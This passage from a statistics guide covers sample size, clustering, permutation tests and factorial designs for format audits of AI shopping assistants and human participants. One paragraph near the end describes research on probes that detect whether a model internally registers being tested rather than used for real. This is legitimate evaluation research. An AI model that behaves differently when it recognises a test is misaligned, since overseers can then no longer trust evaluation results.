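In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 product pairs flipped toward the reference product and 50 flipped away. This gives z = 10/√110, or 0.95, and a P value of about 0.34. Adding another 1,000 pairs that did not flip would leave the P value unchanged, because the test uses only the pairs that flipped, but it would halve the estimated effect from 1 percentage point to 0.5.

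With few flips, the choice of test version can change the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The formula above gives P = 0.033, but an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053, which is not significant. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-P version, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.035. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they checked. The exact version was so conservative that its false positive rate stayed below 4%, which considerably reduced its power.

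An audit can produce very few flips even when it has a reasonable number of cases. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised the number of paired prompts in its refusal test from 30 to 50 after a power calculation, but 50 was still only enough to detect strong asymmetries. To detect a 3:1 imbalance in refusals, the test needs about 30 pairs with differing outcomes, or 60% of its pairs. In a kettle audit with 50 product pairs and a 10% flip rate, only about five pairs would flip. Even if all five flipped in the same direction, the exact P value would be 0.0625.

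Flips caused by the model's randomness don't favor either level on average, but they raise the flip rate and therefore the required sample size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its method by comparing two samples of answers from the same model, where the true effect is zero. The repeated requests used to measure the baseline flip rate allow the same check, since McNemar's test on them should find a significant difference no more than about 5% of the time.

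### When pairing fails

Pairing assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second, but people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A participant who recognizes the kettles may repeat the first choice to be consistent, which would hide a real format effect. One who notices that only the layout has changed may guess the purpose of the study and overcorrect. Showing half the participants one format first and half the other balances out fatigue and practice, but participants may still remember the first version when they answer the second.

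Models can have the same problem if the second request arrives in the same conversation or the assistant stores memories between conversations, so the auditor has to start each request in a new conversation with no stored memories. In other cases pairing is impossible. A live customer who has answered the budget question first can't then answer it second, and a shop's sales records show each purchase in only one format. These audits need separate groups and the larger sample.

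### The minimum detectable effect

When budget or available data fix the sample size, the auditor can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which at 80% power is 2.80 times the standard error. This effect is 6.3 points with 1,000 separate choices per level, and 2.9 points with 1,000 product pairs shown twice and a flip rate of 11%.

In a paired audit, the minimum detectable effect depends on how many choices a dimension flips, so it can differ between dimensions tested on the same cases. With 1,960 product pairs, the minimum would be about 1.4 points for a dimension that flips 5% of choices and 4 points for one that flips 40%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the prompt was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different video frames,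 because adding evidence changed far fewer outcomes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare prompts that varied in format, persona and urgency on the same 164 programming problems. At a 10% flip rate, 164 problems give each comparison within one model a minimum detectable effect of about 7 points.

The minimum detectable effect applies to the true effect, not the estimate. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that, to be significant, an estimate only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, roughly 70% of the minimum detectable effect. In the audit with 1,000 separate choices per level, an estimate of 5 points would be significant even though the minimum detectable effect is 6.3 points.

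### Power calculated after the fact

Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate "observed power", the power the study would have had if the true effect equaled the estimate. In the first price-position audit, the estimate was 1 point with a standard error of 2.2 (P = 0.65), so observed power was about 7%. Hoenig and Heisey show in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this number is only the P value in another form. Any comparison with the same test and P value has the same observed power.

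Suppose a second audit collected a million choices per level and found a difference of 0.03 points. Its P value would also be about 0.65 and its observed power about 7%, but its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to +0.2 points, far inside the 2-point margin. The first audit's interval ran from −3.4 to +5.4. Low observed power therefore doesn't show that a study was too small. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, makes the same point with two medical estimates, one very imprecise and one very precise, that both have an observed power of 7%.

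Calculating power for an effect other than the one observed can also mislead when done after seeing the data. Hoenig and Heisey describe an estimate of 2 with a standard error of about 1.03, which just misses significance. The study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, but the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the true effect is smaller than 4, because the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01.

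Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to a double standard, since power calculations made before a study often rely on equally uncertain estimates of the effect. This is a fair criticism of audits planned around published effect sizes. It applies less when the auditor plans for the smallest effect of interest, because the auditor chooses that value rather than estimating it, although the flip rate in a paired design is still uncertain.

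### What 10,000 observations cost

Suppose each request to a model uses 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 200 of output. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, 10,000 requests cost $60, or half that if the auditor submits them in batches. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's discounted rates for reused text imply an input price of $8 per million tokens. If its output also costs five times as much as its input, 10,000 requests cost about $160, or about $960 if the model also produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer.

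Human participants cost far more. The recruitment platform Prolific recommends paying them at least $12 an hour, or $1 for a five-minute task. Its platform fee is usually 33.3% for academic and non-profit researchers and 42.8% for companies, according to Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*. At those rates, 10,000 participants doing a five-minute task cost a university about $13,300 and a company about $14,300, before any tax. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an alternative to Prolific, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Pricing* page.

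Models also allow pairing, which widens the gap further. To detect a 2-point effect of price position, a university would pay about $26,000 for 19,620 participants making one choice each. The paired audit of Sonnet 4.5 would take 3,920 requests and cost about $24. The formulas assume independent cases, and repeats of the same product pair are not independent, so an auditor who sends 200 pairs to the model 50 times each cannot count the results as 10,000 observations.

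## Which observations count as independent

An audit might present each of 200 product pairs to an assistant 50 times. If the assistant nearly always picks the same product from a given pair, the 49 repeats add little information, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 10,000 responses were independent is far too narrow.

Responses can resemble one another because they share an item, such as a product pair or a scenario. They can also share a participant or a persona, a fictional person the auditor tells the model to play. They can share a wording, which is one of several paraphrases of the same request or description. At the lowest level, responses to repeated queries differ only through the model's randomness. An audit can easily have thousands of repeated queries and only a handful of wordings.

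### The design effect

The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss of information with the design effect. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For groups of equal size it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Intervals widen with its square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22.5% wider, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates.

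Suppose ρ is 0.8 for the kettle pairs. With 50 responses per pair, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the 10,000 responses hold as much information about the choice share as 249 independent ones. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 that 10,000 independent responses would give. Further repeats would barely help, because the responses to one pair never hold more information than 1/ρ independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, that limit is 1.25 per pair, or 250 across the 200 pairs in the audit.

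High correlations between repeated judgments are common. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge the same answers to reasoning questions ten times. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

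A lower correlation can also greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four AI models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, using 120 prompts and five repeats per model. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258, but with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. For the nine prompts that had exact translations, the models named a person in 36.7% of the answers to the English versions and 15.6% of the answers to the local-language versions. The P value for this difference would be about 0.000003 if the 180 answers per language were independent, but it was 0.074 after allowing for clustering by prompt.

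Items that look different can still belong to one group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied math problems generated from templates. Across random draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A kettle audit could have the same problem if its 2,000 product pairs were ten pairs repeated with different brand names.

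The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which measures the spread between whole groups instead of between single responses. Groups can overlap. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), up to 2,700 personas answered each of 116 survey questions, so any two responses could share a question or a persona. When the researchers clustered by both, the large effects remained significant, but several small race and age effects did not. Clustering also needs enough groups. Qiu used a related method, resampling whole groups, on coding benchmarks of 40 tasks. The 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software repositories and never when they came from one.

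Pairing recovers much of the lost information. If the assistant sees each kettle pair 25 times with the price first and 25 times with it last, its preference for one kettle cancels out of the comparison, leaving the variation in the format effect itself. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between pairs and the flip rate is 11%, as in the earlier example, the 5,000 paired comparisons give about as much information as 1,570 independent ones.

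Clustering reduces the effective sample size more when the differences are concentrated in a few clusters. Kotawala calculated design effects for paired comparisons between neighboring models on a leaderboard, grouping the questions into 14 subjects. The median was 1.88, but two comparisons had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because the gap between the models was concentrated in a few subjects. A format effect confined to a few product categories would also produce a large design effect.

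### When wordings move every persona together

Wordings cause a less obvious kind of dependence. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied generative surveys, in which a model answers as many different personas. Each persona was a shopper with a given age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status. For each persona, the model read a customer's sentence about wanting to buy sneakers or boots and answered yes or no to whether the persona would be interested in the product. The study used 100 personas, 50 paraphrases of the sneaker sentence and 25 of the boot sentence, and repeated each pairing of persona and paraphrase 20 times. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families answered 150,000 requests each.

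The statistical model behind the study gives each persona i a baseline probability of saying yes, pᵢ. Wording j then shifts that probability on the log-odds scale:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The shift uⱼ is the same for every persona, and εᵢⱼ is specific to one persona and one wording. The fraction of the wording variance that all personas share is again called ρ. If ρ is zero, a clumsy sentence puts off some personas and attracts others, and the shifts average out over a large group. If ρ is above zero, part of the shift is common to the whole group, and adding personas doesn't average it out. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 in nine of the models. The tenth answered yes every time, so ρ could not be estimated for it.

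To measure the false-positive rate, Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with sneakers, splitting the sneaker sentences into two halves and testing whether the personas preferred one half. They used the standard sign test and Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treat personas as independent. At a nominal level of 0.05, the false-positive rate exceeded 0.8 in some configurations. With 50 personas and five or ten wordings, the sign test's rate was between 0.31 and 0.72 for every model except the one whose answer was always yes.

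More data made the problem worse, because one half of the sentences will always be slightly more appealing by chance, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. The printed model obscures this because it gives the same shift to the sneaker and boot sentences that share a number, so the shifts would cancel in the comparison. In the experiment, those sentences differ and have different shifts.

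The solution is a permutation test that treats wordings, not personas, as the independent units:

1. For each wording, average the responses over all personas and repeats, and subtract the average for one message from the average for the other.
2. Average these differences over the wordings.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
4. The P value is the share of these recalculated averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

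If neither message has an advantage, each wording's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. In the kettle audit, suppose six description templates give price-position effects of +3, +1, +4, −1, +2 and +3 points, an average of 2. Six differences have 64 possible sign patterns, and six of those patterns give an average of at least 2 points in either direction. The P value is therefore 6/64, or 0.094, regardless of how many responses were collected for each template. In the sneaker comparison with 50 personas, the permutation test's false-positive rate stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for the nine models that varied their answers.

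Helm and Priebe then compared sneakers with boots to measure power. Both designs in the table use 50 personas and 5,000 requests per message.

| Model | Power with 5 wordings, 20 repeats | Power with 20 wordings, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3 14B | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 3 3B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
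| Qwen 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The other three models answered yes almost every time, and tests on them had almost no power under either design. Adding personas helped little. With five wordings and 20 repeats, going from 10 personas to 50 changed power from 0.52 to 0.49 for one 14B model and from 0.61 to 0.67 for the other. In nearly all simulated settings, the best allocation had ten times as many wordings as personas or repeats.

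Part of the advantage of 20 wordings comes from the test. Five differences have only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest exact P value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and an exact test can't reach the 5% level. The five-wording figures are above zero presumably because the test samples sign patterns at random, and the estimated P value sometimes falls below 0.05 by chance. An auditor who uses this test needs at least six wordings. The case for more wordings doesn't depend on the test, however, because averaging over 20 shared shifts instead of five cuts the error they cause in half.

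Extra wordings can't make up for testing a single model. Mistral 3 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen 3 8B preferred boots.

### Near-deterministic answers

For some models, repeating a query adds almost no information. Kang's audit of question order tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct follows the QQ equality, a regularity seen in the Clinton–Gore poll. Under this equality, the share of respondents who give different answers to the two questions is about the same in either order. Kang read the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer instead of sampling answers.

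Under a rule fixed in advance, the audit counted a question pair as saturated, meaning its answers varied too little, if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the measured points. The 17 nearly certain pairs mentioned earlier were saturated, and so were 7 of 8 pairs when the model played a survey respondent, although many of its answers changed. In spot checks, 200 sampled pairs of answers per question order agreed with the measured probabilities.

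If an answer has a probability of 99%, 50 repeats of the query would produce it about 49 or 50 times. Reading the probability directly is equivalent to repeating the query infinitely often and saves money, but it still describes one question in one wording. By the design-effect formula, even infinitely many repeats are worth about one observation when ρ is near 1.

Kang labeled the answer options A and B and then swapped the labels. This trivial change of format affected the results much more than chance would. It reversed the verdict on the QQ equality for 4 of 13 question pairs. For one pair, the gap in disagreement between the two question orders went from −0.56 to +0.92, so the average of +0.18 describes neither labeling. An auditor should therefore balance the labels in the same way as the wordings. Other models vary more than the small one Kang tested, as GPT-6.1-sol did in the audit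 by Song and colleagues.

Kang points out that repeated samples from one model, even when they vary, capture the model's own randomness, not the differences between members of a population. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that many simulated answers can look precise while being systematically wrong, and proposes a way to estimate how many real respondents those answers are worth.

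### Separating the sources of variation

An auditor who knows how much each level contributes can decide where more data would help. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a protocol for audits that ask a model for brand recommendations many times. It divides the variance of a response into five parts:

total variance = sampling + phrasing + model + version and time + interactions

Sampling variance comes from the model's random choice of words, and repeating a prompt reduces only this variance. Reducing the variance from how prompts are phrased takes more prompts. Differences between models are systematic, so under the protocol the auditor compares models explicitly. The auditor also checks for drift by comparing early responses with late ones. Interactions, such as a format effect that appears in only one language, are often what the auditor wants to find.

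The number of repeats comes from a pilot of about ten runs. For each combination of model and prompt, the auditor estimates the variance between combinations and the residual variance within them. The reliability of the averages is

G = between variance / (between variance + residual variance/n)

where n is the number of repeats. Setting G to 0.80 gives n = 4 × residual variance / between variance. For 250 different questions the variances were 0.414 and 0.080, so one run was enough. For five versions of a single gift question, the rule gave 56 runs, with a range from 19 to no upper limit, so the pilot settled nothing.

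An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them because the analysis code had used synthetic data in place of the real data. The protocol is also part of a commercial product from a company Żatuchin is affiliated with. However, in a preregistered test on three datasets from other researchers, 37 of 39 reliability predictions were confirmed.

Highly reliable answers can still give an imprecise average. Between-combination differences made up 84% of the variance in the 250-question data, so one run is enough to tell the questions apart. But for estimating the overall average, five answers to one question count as only about 1.15 independent answers. Comparing two versions of one prompt on one model takes many more repeats. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs per version gave a rank-based test only 15% to 19% power to detect a large effect, and 80%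 power required 15 to 25 runs.

A mixed model estimates all these parts together, using one regression that includes the format effect and the variation in responses between items, wordings and other groups. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for using such models in AI testing in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3. The report separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of the same kind.

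What counts as an independent observation depends on whether the 200 product pairs in the audit are the only pairs of interest or a sample from a larger set. If a shop sells only those 200 pairs, differences between pairs are not sampling error. All 10,000 responses then add precision, and the standard error of the choice share is about 0.2 points. If the 200 pairs stand for every pair a customer might compare, the standard error is 3.2 points. The simple formula gives 0.5 points, which is too large in the first case and too small in the second.

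NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, explains that mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods when the agency tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks, but they require more assumptions. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Some of the AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to another. Repeating each question more times would therefore help more with the logic questions, while adding new questions would help more with the table problems.

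Żatuchin says that NIST AI 800-3 recommends mixed models together with simulation-based power analysis. NIST's summary calls mixed models "one promising approach" and does not mention power simulation. The combination still makes sense, because the simple sample-size formulas don't account for several overlapping groups. The auditor takes the variances from a pilot, simulates a thousand audits with a true 2-point effect, and analyzes each with the planned model. The estimated power is the share of simulated audits that produce a significant result.

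The planned model has to let the format effect vary between product pairs and between wordings. A model that gives each pair only its own baseline choice share treats repeats of a pair as independent evidence about format, which again inflates the false positive rate.

### Within-person and between-person designs

With human participants, the auditor also has to decide whether to show each person one format (a between-person design) or both (a within-person design). Showing both removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but risks carry-over from the first format to the second if participants guess the purpose of the study or try to be consistent.

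Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested these concerns in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* by running survey experiments under different designs. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that across six studies, measuring people repeatedly greatly increased precision and introduced little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the test with six classic political science experiments and 13,163 American adults. It also found better precision and minimal bias, but the repeated designs slightly weakened the treatment effects, probably because some participants stood by their earlier answers.

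A slight weakening from carry-over matters little when the aim is to detect an effect. If carry-over shrinks a 2-point effect to 1.8 points, the audit needs about 23% more participants, far fewer than a within-person design can save. The weakening matters more when the aim is to show that an effect lies inside the margin, because the same shrinkage turns a true effect of 2.1 points into 1.9. The political experiments may also understate the problem, because participants who see the same pair of kettles repeatedly can easily guess the purpose of the study.

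An auditor can avoid this by showing each participant both formats but never the same product pair twice. Suppose each participant makes ten choices, five with the price first and five with it last, and the format effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a 2-point effect then takes about 2,160 participants, compared with 19,620 making one choice each. If ten choices take ten minutes and a single choice takes five, the cost to a university falls from about $26,000 to about $5,800. The study still needs many different product pairs, and participants may notice that the format keeps changing.

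Each participant's first choice is free of carry-over and so provides a check. But with 2,160 first choices, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points, so the check would reveal only a severe distortion.

### Spending a fixed budget

For an audit of a model, the variance of the estimated format effect is roughly

variance = S²(wordings)/W + S²(items)/I + S²(residual)/n

where W, I and n are the numbers of wordings, items and paired comparisons, and each S² is the variance of the effect at that level. Repeats increase only n, so they leave the first two terms unchanged.

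The table shows five ways to divide 10,000 requests, or 5,000 paired comparisons. Its figures assume that the effect of price position has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 10 points between product pairs, and that identical requests get different answers 10% of the time.

| Wordings | Product pairs | Repeats per format | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
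| 5 | 200 | 25 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 200 | 25 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

Only the last design can reliably detect a 2-point effect. The figures for five wordings are optimistic, because five values give a poor estimate of the variation between wordings.

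Prompt wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that it accounted for only 0.5% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while differences between questions accounted for 43.4%. The best strategy on MMLU was to add new questions until none were left and then add prompt variants, which halved the error of standard single-prompt testing at the same cost. In a second task, three AI judges rated the safety of 141 responses. Using three prompts and all three judges without repeats cut the standard error by 49%, with nine ratings per response instead of one. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, with 120 ratings per response. Wording may matter more in a shopping audit, where no correct answer constrains the model's choice.

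A pilot can show which case applies if it includes enough items and wordings to measure the variation between them. Earlier results can also show this. Qiu used ten earlier entries on a coding benchmark to predict how much less precise later entries' scores would be if their tasks came from only a few repositories, and three entries worked nearly as well. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

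Without a pilot, the safest design sends each product pair once in each format, uses new pairs instead of repeats, and spreads the pairs over at least 20 wordings. A few hundred repeated requests are still useful because they measure the baseline rate of disagreement. If new pairs are scarce, each one should appear in several wordings before it appears twice in the same wording. A shop that uses a single fixed template needs to test only that wording, but the result applies only to that template.

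## Varying many format dimensions at once

The kettle audit has six format dimensions, and the simplest way to cover them is to change one at a time. The auditor compares a baseline format with six variants, each differing from it in a single dimension. That makes seven groups of choices, or arms. Detecting a 2-point effect takes 9,810 choices per arm, or 68,670 in total. All six comparisons use the baseline arm, so making it larger than the others reduces the total, but only to about 58,400.

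A factorial design varies all six dimensions together. For each choice, the auditor's software sets each dimension independently at random, with equal odds for its two levels, so all 64 formats occur. To estimate the effect of price position, the auditor compares the choices made with the price first to those made with it last. The other five dimensions are balanced across the two groups. The auditor then splits the same data by item order, then by wording, and so on. Because each choice counts toward all six comparisons, 19,620 choices give 9,810 per level for every dimension. At the university rates above, the human version of the audit would cost about $26,000 instead of $92,000.

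The extra variation between formats does not make the estimates noisier than planned, because the sample-size formula already uses the largest variance that a yes-or-no choice can have. Adjusting for a large effect of another dimension can even slightly reduce the number of choices needed. If the preselected default moves the choice share by 27 points, it accounts for about 7% of the variance, so a regression that adjusts for it needs about 7% fewer choices.

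Medical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. The protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial of five forms of support for people with HIV, including counseling sessions and peer mentorship. The researchers calculated that 512 participants would be enough for a factorial experiment, compared with 2,560 across five separate experiments.

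A factorial design saves less when the auditor can show a model the same product pair several times. At a flip rate of 10% per dimension, a one-at-a-time audit needs 1,960 product pairs, each shown in the baseline format and six variants, or 13,720 requests. A factorial audit could show each pair in a random format and then again with all six dimensions switched. Switching all six flips more choices than switching one. If it flips 30% of them, the audit needs about 11,780 requests, and if it flips half, it needs 19,620. Model requests are cheap enough that either design is affordable. A better reason to choose the factorial design is that it tests each dimension under many settings of the other five, whereas the one-at-a-time audit keeps the other five at baseline.

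All of this requires the dimensions to vary independently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rewording affects AI judges, generated paraphrases first and then identified six dimensions of wording, such as how strictly a prompt prescribes the output format. The study coded 50 prompts on these dimensions and found no wording that consistently raised agreement between models. But paraphrases can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the dimensions afterwards.

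### What the saving assumes

An interaction exists when the effect of one dimension depends on the level of another. Suppose that putting the price first adds 3 points to the reference product's share in a list and subtracts 3 points in a table. A factorial audit averages the two and estimates an effect of zero. A one-at-a-time audit finds +3 points if its baseline is a list and −3 points if its baseline is a table. All three estimates are correct, but the first is an average across both layouts and the others each apply to one layout. A shop that always uses lists needs the +3 estimate.

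Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, discuss a trial that gave patients aspirin, a fatty acid called EPA, both or neither to prevent growths in the bowel. Comparing everyone on aspirin with everyone off it, and doing the same for EPA, uses each patient in both comparisons, but it assumes that each treatment works equally well with and without the other. Researchers can rarely rule out an interaction in advance, and a trial large enough to test for one gives up the reduction in sample size that comes from using each patient twice.

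Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments from five leading economics journals and found that 19 were analyzed without interactions. Once they included the interactions, more than half of the results lost statistical significance.

That doesn't mean half of the results were wrong. An analysis that includes interactions usually estimates the effect at the baseline instead of the average effect, and does so from fewer observations. In an experiment with two dimensions, the baseline effect is estimated from half the data and the standard error grows by about 40%, so some results would lose significance even if no interactions existed. In the kettle audit, an analysis with every possible interaction would estimate the baseline effect of price position from two of the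 64 formats, with about 307 choices in each, and the standard error would be 4 points instead of 0.7.

Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that researchers who mainly want the separate effects collect no data on the combinations. In the kettle audit, that means using the seven-arm design, which estimates the effect of each change from the baseline but provides no information about the other 57 formats. A shop with one fixed template might accept that. An assistant that composes a new layout for each customer has no natural baseline, and the factorial average is closer to what its customers see.

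### Why interactions are costly

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a short derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an experiment has N observations with standard deviation σ. A main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the data, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

An interaction is a difference of differences. The auditor calculates the effect of price position in lists, calculates it again in tables, and subtracts one from the other. This involves four averages, each from a quarter of the data, so the standard error is

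√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large. In the kettle audit, the standard errors are 0.71 points for a main effect and 1.43 points for an interaction. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many choices. An interaction half as large needs 16 times as many.

How large an interaction is depends on its shape, as the table shows for price position and layout.

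| Effect in a list | Effect in a table | Average effect | Interaction | Choices needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5 points | +1.5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 313,900 |
| +3 points | +1 point | 2 points | 2 points | 78,500 |
| +4 points | 0 | 2 points | 4 points | 19,600 |
| +3 points | −3 points | 0 | 6 points | 8,700 |

Gelman treats the first row as a reasonable default because an effect that varies only this much can still be recognized as one effect. An audit sized for the main effects has about 10% power to detect such an interaction. Estimates that reach significance in the right direction average about 3.5 points, more than three times the true value. His warning is for researchers who find no main effect and then look for an interaction to report instead.

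The factor of 16 does not apply to every interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types, partly by whether the second variable weakens an effect, removes it or reverses it. The reversal in the last row is the most misleading for an auditor because the average effect is zero, but it requires the smallest sample to detect. Agrawal and Mamidi found a 9-point interaction of this kind, in which the position effect reversed between humor and helpfulness.

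Interactions of intermediate size cause more trouble. An average effect of 1.5 points is within the kettle audit's margin, but the effect could be 2.5 points in lists and 0.5 points in tables. The audit would miss this 2-point interaction about 70% of the time.

Some planning estimates are too optimistic about interactions. In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) had 65 people choose between infographics that varied in color, type of graphic and type of comparison. They estimate that a follow-up with 150 to 200 people could detect a 10-point main effect, and one with 300 to 400 could detect an interaction of similar size. By Gelman's formula, the interaction should require four times as many people as the main effect, not twice as many, unless they are measuring it on a different scale.

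Coding the two levels of each dimension as −1 and +1 doesn't change the power to detect an interaction, but it can make interactions seem as easy to detect as main effects. With this coding, all the regression coefficients have the same standard error. However, the coefficient for a main effect is half the effect, while the coefficient for an interaction is only a quarter of the difference of differences.

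Besides the six main effects, six dimensions also produce 15 interactions between two dimensions and 42 that involve three or more. If none of the two-way interactions existed, testing all 15 at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive in about 54% of audits. It is more sensible to test only two or three, chosen in advance for specific reasons. For example, item order may interact with layout because the first item is at the top of a list but on the left of a table. For the other interactions, the auditor can report intervals without claiming that any effect is present or absent.

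Interactions can matter more than main effects in AI research. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method for measuring whether a model's internal activity reflects that it is being tested, which compares prompts that present a task as a test with prompts that present it as real use. The researchers tried different combinations of test and real-use wordings around the same task text. Depending on the combination, the measure rose or fell with model size, and the range of results included two contradictory published findings. Much of the variation was an interaction between model and prompt, meaning that different prompts ranked the models differently. Researchers can solve that problem by averaging over more prompts, but not by adding test items.

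### Fractional designs

A fractional factorial design uses only some of the possible formats, so the auditor cannot tell some effects apart. The table shows a design for three dimensions that uses four of the eight combinations. The auditor sets item order and wording freely, and those two settings determine the layout.

| Item order | Wording | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Reference product first | Gain | List |
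| Reference product first | Loss | Table |
| Reference product second | Gain | Table |
| Reference product second | Loss | List |

The auditor estimates the effect of layout by comparing the first and last rows with the middle two, but the same comparison also measures the interaction between item order and wording. The estimate therefore equals the true layout effect plus half of that interaction. If coming first helps a product by 4 points more under gain wording than under loss wording, the auditor will estimate a 2-point layout effect even if layout does nothing. Statisticians call two effects aliases when a design can't separate them.

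When an audit tests a larger fraction of the possible format combinations, the effects it estimates tend to be confounded with interactions among more dimensions, which researchers usually expect to be small. The table gives standard designs for the six dimensions of the kettle audit.

| Formats used | Aliases of each main effect | Aliases of each two-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Two-way interactions | Main effects or other two-way interactions |
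| 16 | Three-way interactions and above | Other two-way interactions |
| 32 | A five-way interaction | A four-way interaction |
| 64 | None | None |

A fractional design reduces the number of formats but not the number of choices. The standard error of a main effect depends on the total sample, so the audit needs 19,620 choices whether they are spread over eight formats or 64. Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, treat deciding between complete and reduced designs as a question of managing resources. In the HIV trial, staff have to deliver each combination of services correctly, so fewer combinations make the work easier. In an audit of a shopping assistant, software can compose all 64 formats with no extra work, so there is little reason to accept aliases. If a designer had to draw every screen by hand, the version with 32 formats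 would be a reasonable compromise.

Some experiments can't use every combination, because a prompt with too many instructions can confuse a model. The designs in *TCARD* (2026) therefore limit how many components a prompt may contain while keeping the comparisons nearly balanced. One application screens prompt components using at most 21 evaluation runs. The kettle formats don't need a limit on components, because every screen must have an item order and a layout.

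### The average marginal component effect

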